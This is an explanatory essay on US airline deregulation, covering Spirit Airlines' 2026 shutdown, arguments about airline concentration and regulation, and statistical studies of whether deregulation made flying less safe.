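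The pandemic left Spirit with heavy losses and growing debts. It lost more than $2.5 billion between the start of 2020 and its Chapter 11 filing in November 2024 (Madhani, Yamat and colleagues, 2026, *Spirit Airlines goes out of business after 34 years, ceases operations immediately*). Lawyers at the firm Cleary write in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* that Spirit's plan for this first bankruptcy won broad support and quick approval. But the company carried on much as before and avoided many of the strongest tools that bankruptcy law offers for changing a business's operations, which they think may have led to its second filing in August 2025.

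By then Spirit owed $8.1 billion. It lost $2.76 billion in 2025, more than twice its 2024 loss, even though it had cut its operating expenses by 24 percent. For the first full week of May 2026 it had scheduled 113 nonstop routes, down from 334 a year earlier (Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse* (2026)).

In March 2026, Spirit reached an agreement with its bondholders that would have let it leave bankruptcy by early summer. But the United States had gone to war with Iran in February, and the price of jet fuel rose from $2.12 a gallon that month to $4.16 in May. In its closing statement, Spirit Airlines (2026) blamed this increase and said it needed hundreds of millions of dollars that it could not raise.

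Expensive fuel is especially hard on a low-cost airline. Suppose two airlines each burn $3,000 of fuel on a flight, but one spends $9,000 on everything else and the other only $5,000. If the price of fuel doubles, the first airline's costs rise by 25 percent and the second's by 37.5 percent. The low-cost airline also has more customers who will stay at home if fares go up.

Fuel probably explains when Spirit closed better than it explains why. Weeks before the war, at least two major airlines expected Spirit to shut down within days, according to a report that Reason cites. Spirit had turned down offers from Frontier. Barry Biffle, Frontier's former chief executive, thinks a merger would have saved Spirit, though he had wanted to buy it.

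On April 21, President Trump suggested rescuing Spirit Airlines. Officials were soon discussing $500 million in loans in exchange for warrants, rights to buy a company's shares at a set price. The warrants could have given the government 90 percent of Spirit (Brownell, 2026, *Joe Biden And Donald Trump Crushed Spirit Airlines In Rare Bipartisan Effort*). Fortune (2026) noted that the government had supported many airlines at once after the September 11 attacks and during the pandemic, but had never designed a bailout for just one.

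Trump announced a "final proposal" on May 1, but the talks failed, reportedly because important bondholders did not support the proposal. They may have expected to recover more by selling Spirit's assets than by accepting a new lender and owner. Spirit canceled all its flights early the next morning, leaving some 15,000 to 17,000 people out of work.

The Trump administration blamed the Biden administration for opposing the JetBlue merger. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought Trump shared responsibility because the war had raised fuel prices. It is hard to know whether JetBlue could have saved Spirit. JetBlue would have paid $3.8 billion for a second unprofitable airline just before its own finances worsened, so the merger might have endangered both airlines.

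### Who took over Spirit's routes

Other airlines flew nonstop on all but about 15 of Spirit's last 113 routes, so most of its passengers had an alternative. Some routes, including Fort Lauderdale to San Antonio, lost their only nonstop flights. Frontier already served more than 100 routes that Spirit had flown at some point, and it added nine more for the summer. Several airlines temporarily capped fares for people holding Spirit tickets.

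Within about a month of Spirit's exit, other airlines had replaced most of its seats in Atlanta. In *After Spirit exit, other airlines flood into its former Atlanta routes*, Hurt and Minshew (2026) compared schedules for the rest of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Competitors added about 1.46 million seats on Spirit's 13 former routes, where Spirit had flown more than 1.7 million. Delta, which dominates the airport, added the most, followed by Frontier. Spirit's gates stayed empty while the bankruptcy court prepared to auction its leases.

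This is much better than losing the flights altogether, but a seat on Delta may cost more than the Spirit seat it replaced. A lawyer for Spirit apologized in court to people who might no longer be able to afford to fly, according to the Associated Press' *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget alternatives* (2026).

JetBlue's results suggest that fares rose, though they cannot show how much of the rise came from Spirit's exit and how much from expensive fuel. JetBlue's revenue per available seat-mile was 18.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its business at Fort Lauderdale, formerly Spirit's largest airport, did better than planned (24/7 Wall St.'s *JetBlue Q3 2026* (2026)).

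JetBlue still lost $257 million in the quarter because its fuel costs rose by 61 percent. It had $2.2 billion in cash and other available funds and $8.4 billion in debt, according to Walsh (2026), in *Joanna Geraghty Rejects Bankruptcy as JetBlue Holds $2.2 Billion*. Geraghty, the chief executive, said in October that JetBlue was not negotiating with its creditors or planning to restructure its debt (Vasile (2026), in *JetBlue Stays Course on JetForward, Will Not Look to Restructure Debt*).

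The creditors are preparing for the possibility anyway. Lenders holding about 55 percent of the debt have signed a cooperation agreement, according to the German trade site airliners.de (*Mehrheit der Jetblue-Gläubiger schließt Kooperationsvereinbarung ab*). Creditors typically use such agreements to stop a company from making separate deals with some of them that hurt the others. JetBlue may also struggle to find a buyer, since Kirby ruled out a purchase by United in June (Corry, 2026, *United Airlines Scott Kirby rules out JetBlue merger*).

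### Whether a few large airlines were inevitable

Spirit's closure revived an old argument about whether the industry can support more than a few airlines. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor and former adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, doubts that it can. In *How to Think About Spirit's Failure* (2026), he argues that if airlines can survive only through constant mergers or government bailouts, the industry is more like a public utility than a competitive market. He and the consumer advocate William McGee have proposed new regulation in the paper *How to Fix Flying*. According to Dayen (2026), McGee traces Spirit's failure to deregulation.

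Their case rests partly on the economics of networks. A large network fills planes with connecting passengers and makes a loyalty program more valuable, so many travelers prefer a big airline even when a smaller one is cheaper. Airlines also have a strong incentive to sell their last seats at almost any price, because carrying one more passenger costs very little. Fares may then fall too low to cover the cost of planes and crews, and the weaker airlines close or merge until only a few remain. If that is bound to happen, the practical choice is whether to regulate the resulting oligopoly.

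The failure of nearly all the new airlines supports this view, as do the industry's thin profits, which Dempsey blamed on deregulation. Airlines earned $6.0 billion in 2025, or roughly $7 each time a passenger boarded a flight, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *US Airlines gained $6.0 billion in 2025, a decrease over 2024* (2026). A modest rise in fuel prices could eliminate that profit.

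Borenstein and Rose reply that airlines also complained of inadequate profits under the CAB. If competition made it impossible to earn a return, investors would eventually stop buying planes, but airlines and analysts have complained far more often about too much investment than too little. The cost studies also provide little evidence that a few giant airlines can serve the country most cheaply. Those studies are a good answer to the claim that size lowers costs, but a weaker one to the claim that size attracts customers.

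People who defend free entry put more of the blame on government policy. The Department of Transportation approved mergers between direct competitors in 1986, and the three mergers that reduced seven large airlines to four all needed the government to let them proceed. Borenstein and Rose think that hubs and loyalty programs pushed the industry toward concentration and that merger policy made it worse. They leave open how much of the change was inevitable.

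Newcomers also need gates and takeoff and landing slots, which are scarce at the busiest airports. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends building more gates and recruiting more air traffic controllers so that smaller airlines can grow without merging. Federal law also restricts entry by limiting foreign ownership and barring foreign airlines from domestic routes.

Europe offers some evidence that such barriers matter. The European Union opened its internal market in the 1990s, and its airlines may now fly between any two member countries. By the summer of 2006, no-frills airlines offered 18 percent of the weekly seats in Europe and close to half on routes to or from Britain. They tended to use secondary airports, so they did not have to compete for gates at a rival's hub. But even in Europe, two companies, Ryanair and easyJet, carried more than half of no-frills traffic.

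Defenders of free entry disagree about mergers. Those who blame lax merger policy would have blocked more of them, while Reason faults the government for blocking JetBlue's purchase of Spirit. These positions are compatible if the government should stop mergers between healthy competitors but let a failing airline sell itself. That distinction is hard to apply because many airlines in trouble recover, and Spirit was still two years from closing when the judge had to decide.

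Many routes have too few passengers to fill several airlines' planes, so some concentration on individual routes was probably unavoidable. It is harder to argue that the country had to end up with four large airlines instead of six or seven. Seven were operating in 2007, although five of them had been through bankruptcy and might have shrunk or closed without merging.

Regulating airlines as public utilities would not necessarily increase competition. The average route was more concentrated in 1979, just after four decades of CAB control, than in any later year that Borenstein and Rose studied. The CAB had mostly used its power to keep fares up, which weakens the argument that concentration does less harm when a regulator limits fares. Leff argues on his blog View from the Wing that deregulation lowered fares and expanded service, though how much it lowered fares depends heavily on how regulation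 would otherwise have developed.

A new regulator that fixed fares would also risk bringing back the half-empty planes of the CAB years. It could prevent this by also limiting the number of flights, but then officials would have to decide how much service each city needs. Congress already does a little of this for small towns. In 1978 it guaranteed them subsidized service for ten years, and that service still exists, without any control over fares elsewhere.

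## Whether flying became more dangerous after deregulation

Some critics of deregulation predicted that it would cause crashes. The pilot and author John Nance made this case in his 1986 book *Blind Trust*. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) summarizes the argument that price competition would push airlines to spend less on safety, and that free entry would let in companies with little experience. Riskier commuter planes would also replace jets in smaller towns, and the extra flights would crowd the airspace. According to *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991), Dempsey wrote in 1990 that price competition had already harmed safety.

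The spending part of the argument assumes that airlines did more for safety than the FAA's rules required. Oster notes that the established airlines had long said they did.

*Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) treats safety as the result of airlines' economic incentives, government inspection, and infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changed the incentives directly. It also brought more airlines and flights, so the government needed more inspectors and controllers to keep up. Moses and Savage thought the government had failed to provide them. If accidents had risen for that reason, reformers could have blamed Congress instead of competition, but passengers would have been in just as much danger.

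### The accident trend

McKenzie, an economist who supported deregulation, found that the major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990. An accident here means an event with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Average passenger deaths fell from 168 to 122 a year, even though far more people were flying. But flying had been getting safer for decades, so the later averages could have been lower even if deregulation had slowed the improvement.

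In *Fear of Flying?* (1991), Nancy Rose looked for such a slowdown. She fitted a trend to the logarithm of the large airlines' annual accidents per million departures from 1955 to 1977. This kind of trend assumes that the rate falls by the same percentage every year. At 7 percent a year, for example, ten accidents per million departures become about five after ten years and a little over two after twenty.

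Rose then extended the trend beyond 1977 and found that the actual rates stayed close to it. She also used data up to 1990 to test whether the rate had jumped or changed direction after deregulation, and found no statistically significant change. Rates in the last four years were slightly above the trend. Rose thought this might be chance, and she doubted that an effect appearing only after ten years was caused by deregulation.

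Savage had data up to 1996, and the later years looked worse. Accidents per departure had fallen by 5.6 percent a year in the 1960s and 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s, but they fell by only 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s and rose slightly in the 1990s. By the mid-1990s the accident rate was well above the trend he had fitted to the years from 1960 to 1978 and extended forward.

The choice of starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. Accidents per departure barely fell in the 1950s, so including the end of that decade makes Rose's trend less steep. Savage starts his trend when jets were spreading and assumes that the rapid progress of those years would continue. When he repeated Rose's statistical test with data up to 1996, he also found no break after 1978.

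Passenger deaths per mile kept falling in line with the earlier trend until five very deadly crashes between 1994 and 1996. The rate fell partly because the average trip grew from 825 to 990 miles. Most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, so longer trips alone would cut deaths per mile by about 17 percent without making any flight safer. But accidents also became easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 percent of the passengers on board in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the 1990s.

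A critic could still argue that deregulation had stopped accidents from becoming rarer. Savage replied that the earlier progress came from new technology, mainly jets and better air traffic control, and that technology had hardly changed since 1980. He thought it a stretch to blame deregulation for that lack of change. The Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were such good designs that airlines would probably have kept them without deregulation, and cheap fuel gave airlines less reason to buy new planes. The FAA, not the airlines, had failed to modernize air traffic control.

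His point about planes is debatable. Under the CAB, airlines had competed partly by flying newer aircraft, so a regulated industry might have replaced its fleet sooner. But people in aviation still disagreed about whether the newest jets were any safer.

### What set the accidents off

If airlines were neglecting maintenance, equipment failures should have caused more accidents. In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn (1987) sorted accidents by the event that set each one off. They counted every mechanical or electrical failure as an equipment failure, whether or not better maintenance could have prevented it. The table gives their rates for the trunk and local service airlines, in accidents per million departures.

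| What began the accident | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened in turbulence | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private aircraft in the area | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
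| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents from equipment failure fell the most, the opposite of what the critics predicted. The "other" category rose, partly because Oster and Zorn put nine accidents from 1984 and 1985 there whose causes investigators had not yet published. Their rates imply about 12 accidents from equipment failure in the later period. Even if all nine had also been equipment failures on these airlines, the equipment-failure rate would have been about half what it was before 1979.

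Better-designed aircraft could have concealed a decline in maintenance, but a study by Kennet gives some evidence against this. Rose reports that Kennet examined the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the engines went longer between visits to the repair shop but were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may have been cutting unnecessary maintenance. Still, 42 engines are too few to rule out a small increase in risk.

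Reports of near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other, seemed to support the critics. Dempsey pointed out that the number rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. McKenzie replied that 1982 was an unusually low starting point and that the number had fallen to 456 by 1990, below the 504 reported in 1978. The count also depends on pilots' willingness to report. Pilots filed 1,350 reports in 1971, when those who reported were immune from penalties, and 231 the next year, after the government withdrew the immunity.

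Critics at a 1987 conference argued that the harm was still to come, because airlines were still benefiting from the well-qualified pilots they had hired and the good care they had taken of their planes in better times. There was some evidence for this. Moses and Savage cite a Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots had become considerably less experienced, especially at commuter and smaller jet airlines. The foundation had no stake in bringing back regulation. In April 1988, a presidential commission found nothing to support the critics' argument, but it was too early to know whether they were right.

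### Commuter airlines in place of jets

Once the large airlines, known as trunk airlines, were free to leave unprofitable routes, they took their jets out of many small towns, and commuter airlines with propeller planes replaced them. From 1979 to 1985, the commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the trunk airlines. Passengers in those towns therefore seemed to face more than three times the risk.

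Oster and Zorn thought this comparison was misleading. The 20 largest commuter airlines provided most of the replacement service, and they had only 0.67 deaths per million boardings. Their flights also made fewer stops, and every stop adds a takeoff and a landing. On 60 routes where commuters had replaced jets, the average number of stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Rose combined the two corrections. The risk was 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet (0.38 × 1.59) and 0.87 on a large commuter airline (0.67 × 1.30), or about 45 percent higher.

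Oster and Zorn also noted that the large commuter airlines were about as safe as the local service airlines had been before 1979, when the latter had 0.65 deaths per million boardings. This comparison favors the commuters, because the local service airlines' rate fell to 0.01 over the next seven years. But they had hardly any deaths in that period, and such luck might not have lasted.

The FAA tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines in 1978, the year of the Act. Oster says the agency had been working on the changes since the early 1970s for unrelated reasons. The new rules raised standards for pilots' qualifications, training and maintenance, and specified the equipment a plane needed. The table shows passenger deaths per million boardings on commuter airlines.

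| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next 30 | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| Whole industry | 2.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |

The largest commuters already did most of what the new rules required, and at first their record hardly changed. Death rates at the smaller ones fell by about two-thirds, which suggests the rules worked. More reliable aircraft also helped. About three-quarters of the commuter fleet had piston engines in 1978, but by 1994 nearly three-quarters had turboprops. Savage attributes this change to the growth in traffic, so deregulation may have made commuter flying safer by giving the airlines enough passengers to fill bigger planes.

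Commuter airlines had been free to choose their routes since 1952, under looser safety rules than the jet airlines. In the late 1970s they were at least six times as dangerous as the jet airlines. They became much safer after the FAA tightened the rules, although they could still enter markets freely. This suggests that safety rules and aircraft mattered more than controls on entry.

Hubs also exposed some passengers to more takeoffs and landings. The share of trips with a change of plane rose from 27.3 percent in 1978 to 32.8 percent in 1990. If everyone else flew nonstop, the average trip went from 1.27 flights to 1.33. That increase of about 4 percent is small compared with the fall in accidents per flight.

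### Fewer people on the road

Some people also began flying instead of driving because fares were lower and flights were more frequent. Driving was much more dangerous, with 12.8 deaths per billion passenger-miles in the late 1980s, compared with 0.27 for airlines. Savage estimated how deregulation had changed the number of deaths each year in the air and on the road.

| Effect of deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
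|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Jet airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Commuter airlines replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Less driving | −205 to −307 |
| Net effect | −193 to −298 |

The estimates for air travel are simple calculations. For example, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy operated about 960,000 flights a year, and large airlines had 17.7 deaths per million flights. Savage assumed that weak finances raised the accident rate by 14.8 percent, which gives 2.5 extra deaths a year.

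These figures are rough, but correcting them could hardly change the overall result. About 110 airline passengers a year died in crashes in the mid-1990s. Even if deregulation had caused every one of those deaths, saving 205 lives on the road would outweigh them.

The result therefore depends on the estimate for driving, which comes from a statistical model that Savage built with Lance Bylow. They estimated that deregulation lowered fares by 8.6 percent and increased the number of flights by 6.7 percent, and that people drove 2.2 percent fewer miles as a result. They took into account that rural roads are more dangerous than average and that airline passengers tend to be safer drivers.

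Other estimates differ greatly. McKenzie and the economist John Warner estimated that the shift from driving to flying saved just under 1,700 lives a year. Rose found this implausible because it implied that people drove 43 billion fewer miles a year, or about 86 billion passenger-miles with two people in each car. Air travel had grown by only about 140 billion passenger-miles between 1975 and 1985, so most of that growth would have had to come from people flying instead of driving.

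McKenzie also made a much lower estimate of about 27 lives saved on the road each year, using the FAA's assumption that only 5 percent of additional air travel replaces driving. Subtracting Savage's estimate of 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air leaves a net saving of 15 to 18 lives a year, which is too small to be sure of given how rough the estimates are.

Even 27 may be too high, because it assumes that deregulation greatly increased air travel. McKenzie calculated that traffic in 1988 was 41 percent above its earlier trend, but Borenstein and Rose's figures show slower percentage growth after 1978 than before. McKenzie probably extended the earlier trend as a straight line, which traffic growing by a steady percentage would eventually exceed even without deregulation. Deregulation probably prevented some road deaths, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

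### The record since 2000

Flying has become much safer since 1987, when critics said the harm from deregulation was still to come. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett found in 2024 that commercial flying had become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. According to MIT News, passengers were about 39 times safer per boarding than in 1968 to 1977. Barnett's figures cover the whole world, so American deregulation cannot explain them, but they make it harder to argue that deregulation did lasting damage.

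In November 2001, an American Airlines jet crashed in New York and killed 265 people. The United States then went more than 23 years without another crash on nearly that scale. *Counting Up, Counting Down*, a post on the airline pilot's blog Ask the Pilot, recalls how ordinary such disasters once were. When a Delta jet crashed in Boston in 1973 and killed 89 people, the story barely made the front page of the *New York Times*.

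Smaller crashes still happened, including two on regional airlines, the successors of the commuter airlines. One killed 49 people in Kentucky in 2006, and the other killed 50 near Buffalo, New York, in 2009. Accidents of all kinds continued, though few were fatal. Kiplinger's *Is Flying in America Still Safe?* reports that the yearly number has ranged from 15 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, to 40 in 2005 and 2019.

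Oster attributes most of the improvement in safety to better equipment and training. Planes now warn pilots about nearby aircraft and high ground, engines fail less often, and crews learn to catch one another's mistakes. Some of these improvements spread only in the 1990s or later. This fits Savage's view that the accident rate had stopped falling because technology had stopped advancing.

The long run ended on January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet flying for American Airlines near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published its findings a year later. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures by the FAA and the Army. The FAA had let helicopters fly directly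 beneath the path of landing airliners and had not acted on data showing repeated close calls.

Heavy traffic had made it harder for the controllers to notice the danger, so the collision gives some support to the critics' warning about congestion. The crash fits Moses and Savage's argument better, because the main failures were in government oversight and airspace design. The investigation did not trace the collision to cost-cutting by an airline.

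A team that reviewed close calls for the FAA in 2023 had already warned about inadequate funding, old technology and a shortage of controllers, according to Fortune (2025). Skores (2026) reported in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* that aircraft were still coming too close together in August 2026. In November, a task group found that safety gaps remained around Reagan National, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026).

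That same month, the journalist James Fallows asked in *The New York Times Magazine* whether flying was becoming less safe. The NTSB publicly criticized the article and called aviation "incredibly safe". Daleo (2026) points out in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that Fallows's data showed accident rates had generally fallen or held steady in recent years. Driving remains far more dangerous. More than 855,000 people died in car crashes between September 2001 and early 2025, according to Streetsblog USA (2025).

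### The safety rules stayed in force

This evidence doesn't show what would happen if a government also stopped regulating safety. The FAA could still ground an airline's planes or refuse to certify the airline, and many of its rules became stricter. In 1997, for example, it extended the large airlines' rules to commuter planes with as few as ten seats. After the 2009 crash near Buffalo, Congress passed a law that generally requires new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience.

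The accident record therefore covers an industry first under both economic and safety regulation, then under safety regulation alone. McKenzie defended the Act by pointing out that "safety was never deregulated." For the same reason, the Act's supporters cannot cite the accident record as proof that competition keeps airlines safe without safety rules.

Competition might have given airlines some reason to operate safely, but passengers cannot easily judge how safe an airline is. Rose reviewed studies of how markets respond to crashes. In one, an airline's share price fell by an average of about 1.5 percent in the two days after a fatal crash. Following deregulation, airlines may also have lost some passengers after a crash, but mostly for no more than two months.

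The manufacturer McDonnell Douglas suffered a much larger loss after one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people. Its market value fell by about 10 percent in four days, then by about another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose thought investors may have been reacting more to the FAA than to the damage to the company's reputation.

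## Whether new airlines were less safe than established ones

New airlines made so few of the flights that a group of dangerous ones could have had little effect on the industry's overall accident record. Concern about new airlines began in January 1982, when an Air Florida Boeing 737 crashed after takeoff from Washington, killing 70 of its 74 passengers. Savage attributes the crash partly to poor certification of the airline's pilots.

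Researchers soon compared new airlines with established ones. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the risk of death, and Oster and Zorn looked at fatal and nonfatal accidents separately. Kanafani and Keeler (1989) and Evans (1989), whose work Rose reviews, compared accidents of all kinds. Two later comparisons, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) and a short analysis by Savage, cover the early 1990s.

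| Study | Years | Airlines counted as new | Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | 19 jet airlines that deregulation created or greatly enlarged | Death risk per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Start-ups and former intrastate and charter airlines | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.90 | 0.22 |
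| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | 25 airlines, including Southwest | All accidents | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Evans | Early 1970s to 1987 | Entrants since 1978, under a narrow and a broad definition | All accidents, other things equal | About 44% of the established rate | – |
| GAO | 1990–94 | 79 airlines in their first five years | All accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.60 | 0.36 |
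| Savage | 1991–95 | 14 jet airlines | Accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures | 7.59 | 5.05 |

In the 1980s, new airlines had a worse record than established ones on deaths, but not on accidents in general. In the 1990s, they had a worse record on most measures.

### The risk of death per flight

Barnett and Higgins measured death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight is killed. They added up the share of passengers killed in each fatal accident and divided by the number of flights. If an airline makes a million flights and has one crash that kills everyone on board and another that kills a quarter of the passengers, the risk is 1.25 in a million, or 1 in 800,000. A crash that kills all 30 passengers on a small jet counts the same as one that kills all 300 on a large one.

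*Airline Safety* (Higgins 1987), the master's thesis that preceded the article, gives the details for 17 new airlines. Higgins included only jet airlines that had started scheduled service after October 1978 or expanded at least fivefold since then. Air Florida was the only former intrastate airline that had grown enough, so Higgins left out Southwest and Pacific Southwest.

The 17 airlines made about 1.67 million flights and had three fatal accidents. Besides the Air Florida crash, a World Airways jet accident on landing in January 1982 killed two of 196 passengers, and a Midwest Express jet crashed on takeoff in September 1985, killing all 31 people on board. The shares of passengers killed were 0.95, 0.01 and 1.00, for a total of 1.96. Dividing that total by the number of flights gives a passenger's risk of death per flight as 1 in 855,000, compared with 1 in 10.6 million on the established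 airlines from 1977 to 1986. The later article, which covered 19 new airlines and slightly different years, reported that the risk on new airlines was twelve times as high.

Higgins then calculated how likely such a bad record would be if the new airlines were as safe as the established ones. At the established airlines' rate, the new airlines' 1.67 million flights would have produced about 0.16 crashes that killed nearly everyone on board, but there were two. Higgins used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of rare, independent events when the expected number is known. The chance of two or more such crashes was about 1 percent.

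Higgins did not count the December 1985 crash of an Arrow Air jet because the plane was on a military charter. Including it would have cut the chance to about a tenth of 1 percent. Removing one of the two worst crashes would still have left the new airlines with about six times the established airlines' risk.

This is fairly strong evidence that the new airlines as a group were more dangerous, but it cannot show which ones were. Midwest Express had made only 11,435 flights, so a single crash gave it a worse record than all but one of the 122 international airlines in the thesis. People Express made 523,000 flights without a passenger death, but an airline with the average risk for new airlines would have had about a 54 percent chance of avoiding a major crash over that many flights, so its record is weak evidence that it was safer than the others. Higgins concluded that the data were too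 sparse to tell whether the new airlines differed from one another.

The risk was also small in absolute terms. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, calculated that someone who took a random domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in an accident. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 per flight, the figure would be about 2,400 years.

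### Other ways to count the same crashes

Oster and Zorn also found that new airlines had a fatal accident rate about four times that of the established airlines. But this probably doesn't independently confirm Higgins's result. Their published rates fit a record of three fatal accidents in about 3.3 million departures, and these were most likely the same three accidents that Higgins counted. Oster and Zorn counted about twice as many flights as Higgins because they included the former intrastate airlines.

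A broader definition of "new" therefore makes the new airlines look safer. The two studies also counted the World Airways accident differently, as one full fatal accident in Oster and Zorn's rate but as only 1 percent of a crash in the other study's death risk per flight.

Whether World belongs in the group is debatable. From 1981 to 1985 it had two accidents in so few scheduled flights that its rate exceeded 51 per million departures. The next highest rate among the 35 airlines in a sample Rose used was 12.5. World's long experience with charters also makes its record a poor guide to the safety of newly founded airlines.

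The difference nearly disappears in passenger deaths per million boardings. The new airlines had 0.42, close to the trunks' 0.38, though the local service airlines had almost none. The trunks' rate was high partly because of the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago, which killed 259 passengers. That crash counts more than eight times as much as the Midwest Express crash by this measure. Death risk per flight gives the two crashes equal weight, which makes it a better measure when crashes are few and chance determines whether a large plane is among them.

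New airlines had nonfatal accidents at rates similar to those of established airlines. They had 0.90 serious ones per million departures, compared with 0.86 for the trunks and 0.77 for the local service airlines. Their rate of minor accidents was 1.51, between the trunks' 1.30 and the local service airlines' 1.53. According to Rose, the new airlines and the trunks differed significantly on only one of Oster and Zorn's six measures, fatal accidents.

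Oster and Zorn also attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at the new airlines, compared with 0.16 at the trunks. The new airlines had 3.3 million departures, so their rate amounts to just two accidents.

### All accidents in the 1980s

Kanafani and Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985. They looked at accidents, near midair collisions, inspection results and maintenance spending, and could not show that new airlines were less safe on any of these measures. They found weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near midair collisions, though Rose warns that new airlines may just have reported fewer of them.

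Kanafani and Keeler's failure to find a difference in accidents between new and established airlines is not strong evidence that there was none. Accident rates varied enormously among the 25 new airlines, as expected when many of them made few flights, so a real difference in the average would be hard to detect. Kanafani and Keeler also grouped the airlines oddly, classifying Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established, although both had begun as intrastate airlines. They counted Braniff and Continental as new after the two old airlines emerged from bankruptcy, though they made a separate allowance for each in the statistics.

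Evans studied 105 airlines and reached a conclusion more favorable to new airlines. From his published coefficients, which allow for other differences between carriers, Rose calculated that new airlines had about 44 percent of the accident rate of established airlines after 1978. The result hardly changed when Evans counted only completely new companies, so including experienced charter and intrastate airlines does not explain it. He suggested that the government may have watched newly certified airlines more closely.

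Evans's estimate compares a new airline with an established one that is similar in the other respects the model covers. If new airlines tended to be weaker in those respects, their passengers faced extra risk that the estimate leaves out.

The studies of deaths and the studies of all accidents may not contradict each other. Most accidents kill nobody, and many involve a single injury, such as a passenger thrown from a seat in turbulence. An airline could have an average number of these and still be more likely to crash. The difference in deaths could also be due to chance, since it depends on so few crashes.

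Arnold Barnett later examined whether airlines with more nonfatal events also had a higher death risk. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, part of a study of what safety data the FAA should publish, reports his results for the major airlines from 1990 to early 1996. The correlation with death risk was −0.10 for incidents, which are events less serious than accidents, and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and zero is none. Airlines with more of these events therefore tended to have a slightly lower death risk.

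These results are a reason not to treat a good record on all accidents as proof of a low risk of death. They do not show that minor accidents make an airline safer, because the major airlines had so few fatal crashes that the pattern could be due to chance.

### GAO's figures for the early 1990s

GAO counted an airline as new during its first five years of scheduled domestic service and as established after that. Twenty airlines changed groups during the study. Earlier researchers had usually called an airline new if it had entered interstate service after 1978, a definition that would still have included Southwest in the 1990s. At the FAA's suggestion, GAO also classed former air taxi companies as established, along with airlines that had needed a new certificate after changing their operations. Its new airlines were therefore mostly companies with little experience.

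From 1990 to 1994, new airlines had 13 accidents in 2.16 million departures, or 0.60 per 100,000. Established airlines had 180 accidents in 50.5 million departures, or 0.36 per 100,000. But commuter airlines made 86 percent of the new airlines' departures and only 34 percent of the established airlines'. Among established airlines, commuters had a higher accident rate than large airlines, so part of the gap reflects the type of airline rather than its age.

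GAO did not correct for this, but its table has the figures needed to do so. If new commuter airlines and new large airlines had each matched the accident rate of their established counterparts, they would have had about 9.5 accidents in total. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of 13 or more accidents would then be about 16 percent, so the overall difference could easily be luck.

New commuter airlines had almost the same accident rate as established ones, at 0.48 per 100,000 departures compared with 0.46. But new large airlines, which mostly flew jets, had a rate of 1.35, compared with 0.30 for established large airlines.

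The figure of 1.35 comes from only four accidents in 295,637 departures. At the established airlines' rate, that many departures would have produced 0.9 accidents. The probabilities below are again calculated from GAO's figures, not published by GAO.

| Accidents at new large airlines | Chance if they were as safe as established ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 4.9% |
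| 4 or more | 1.3% |

A result this bad would be unusual if new large airlines were as safe as established ones, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to about 11 times the established airlines' rate.

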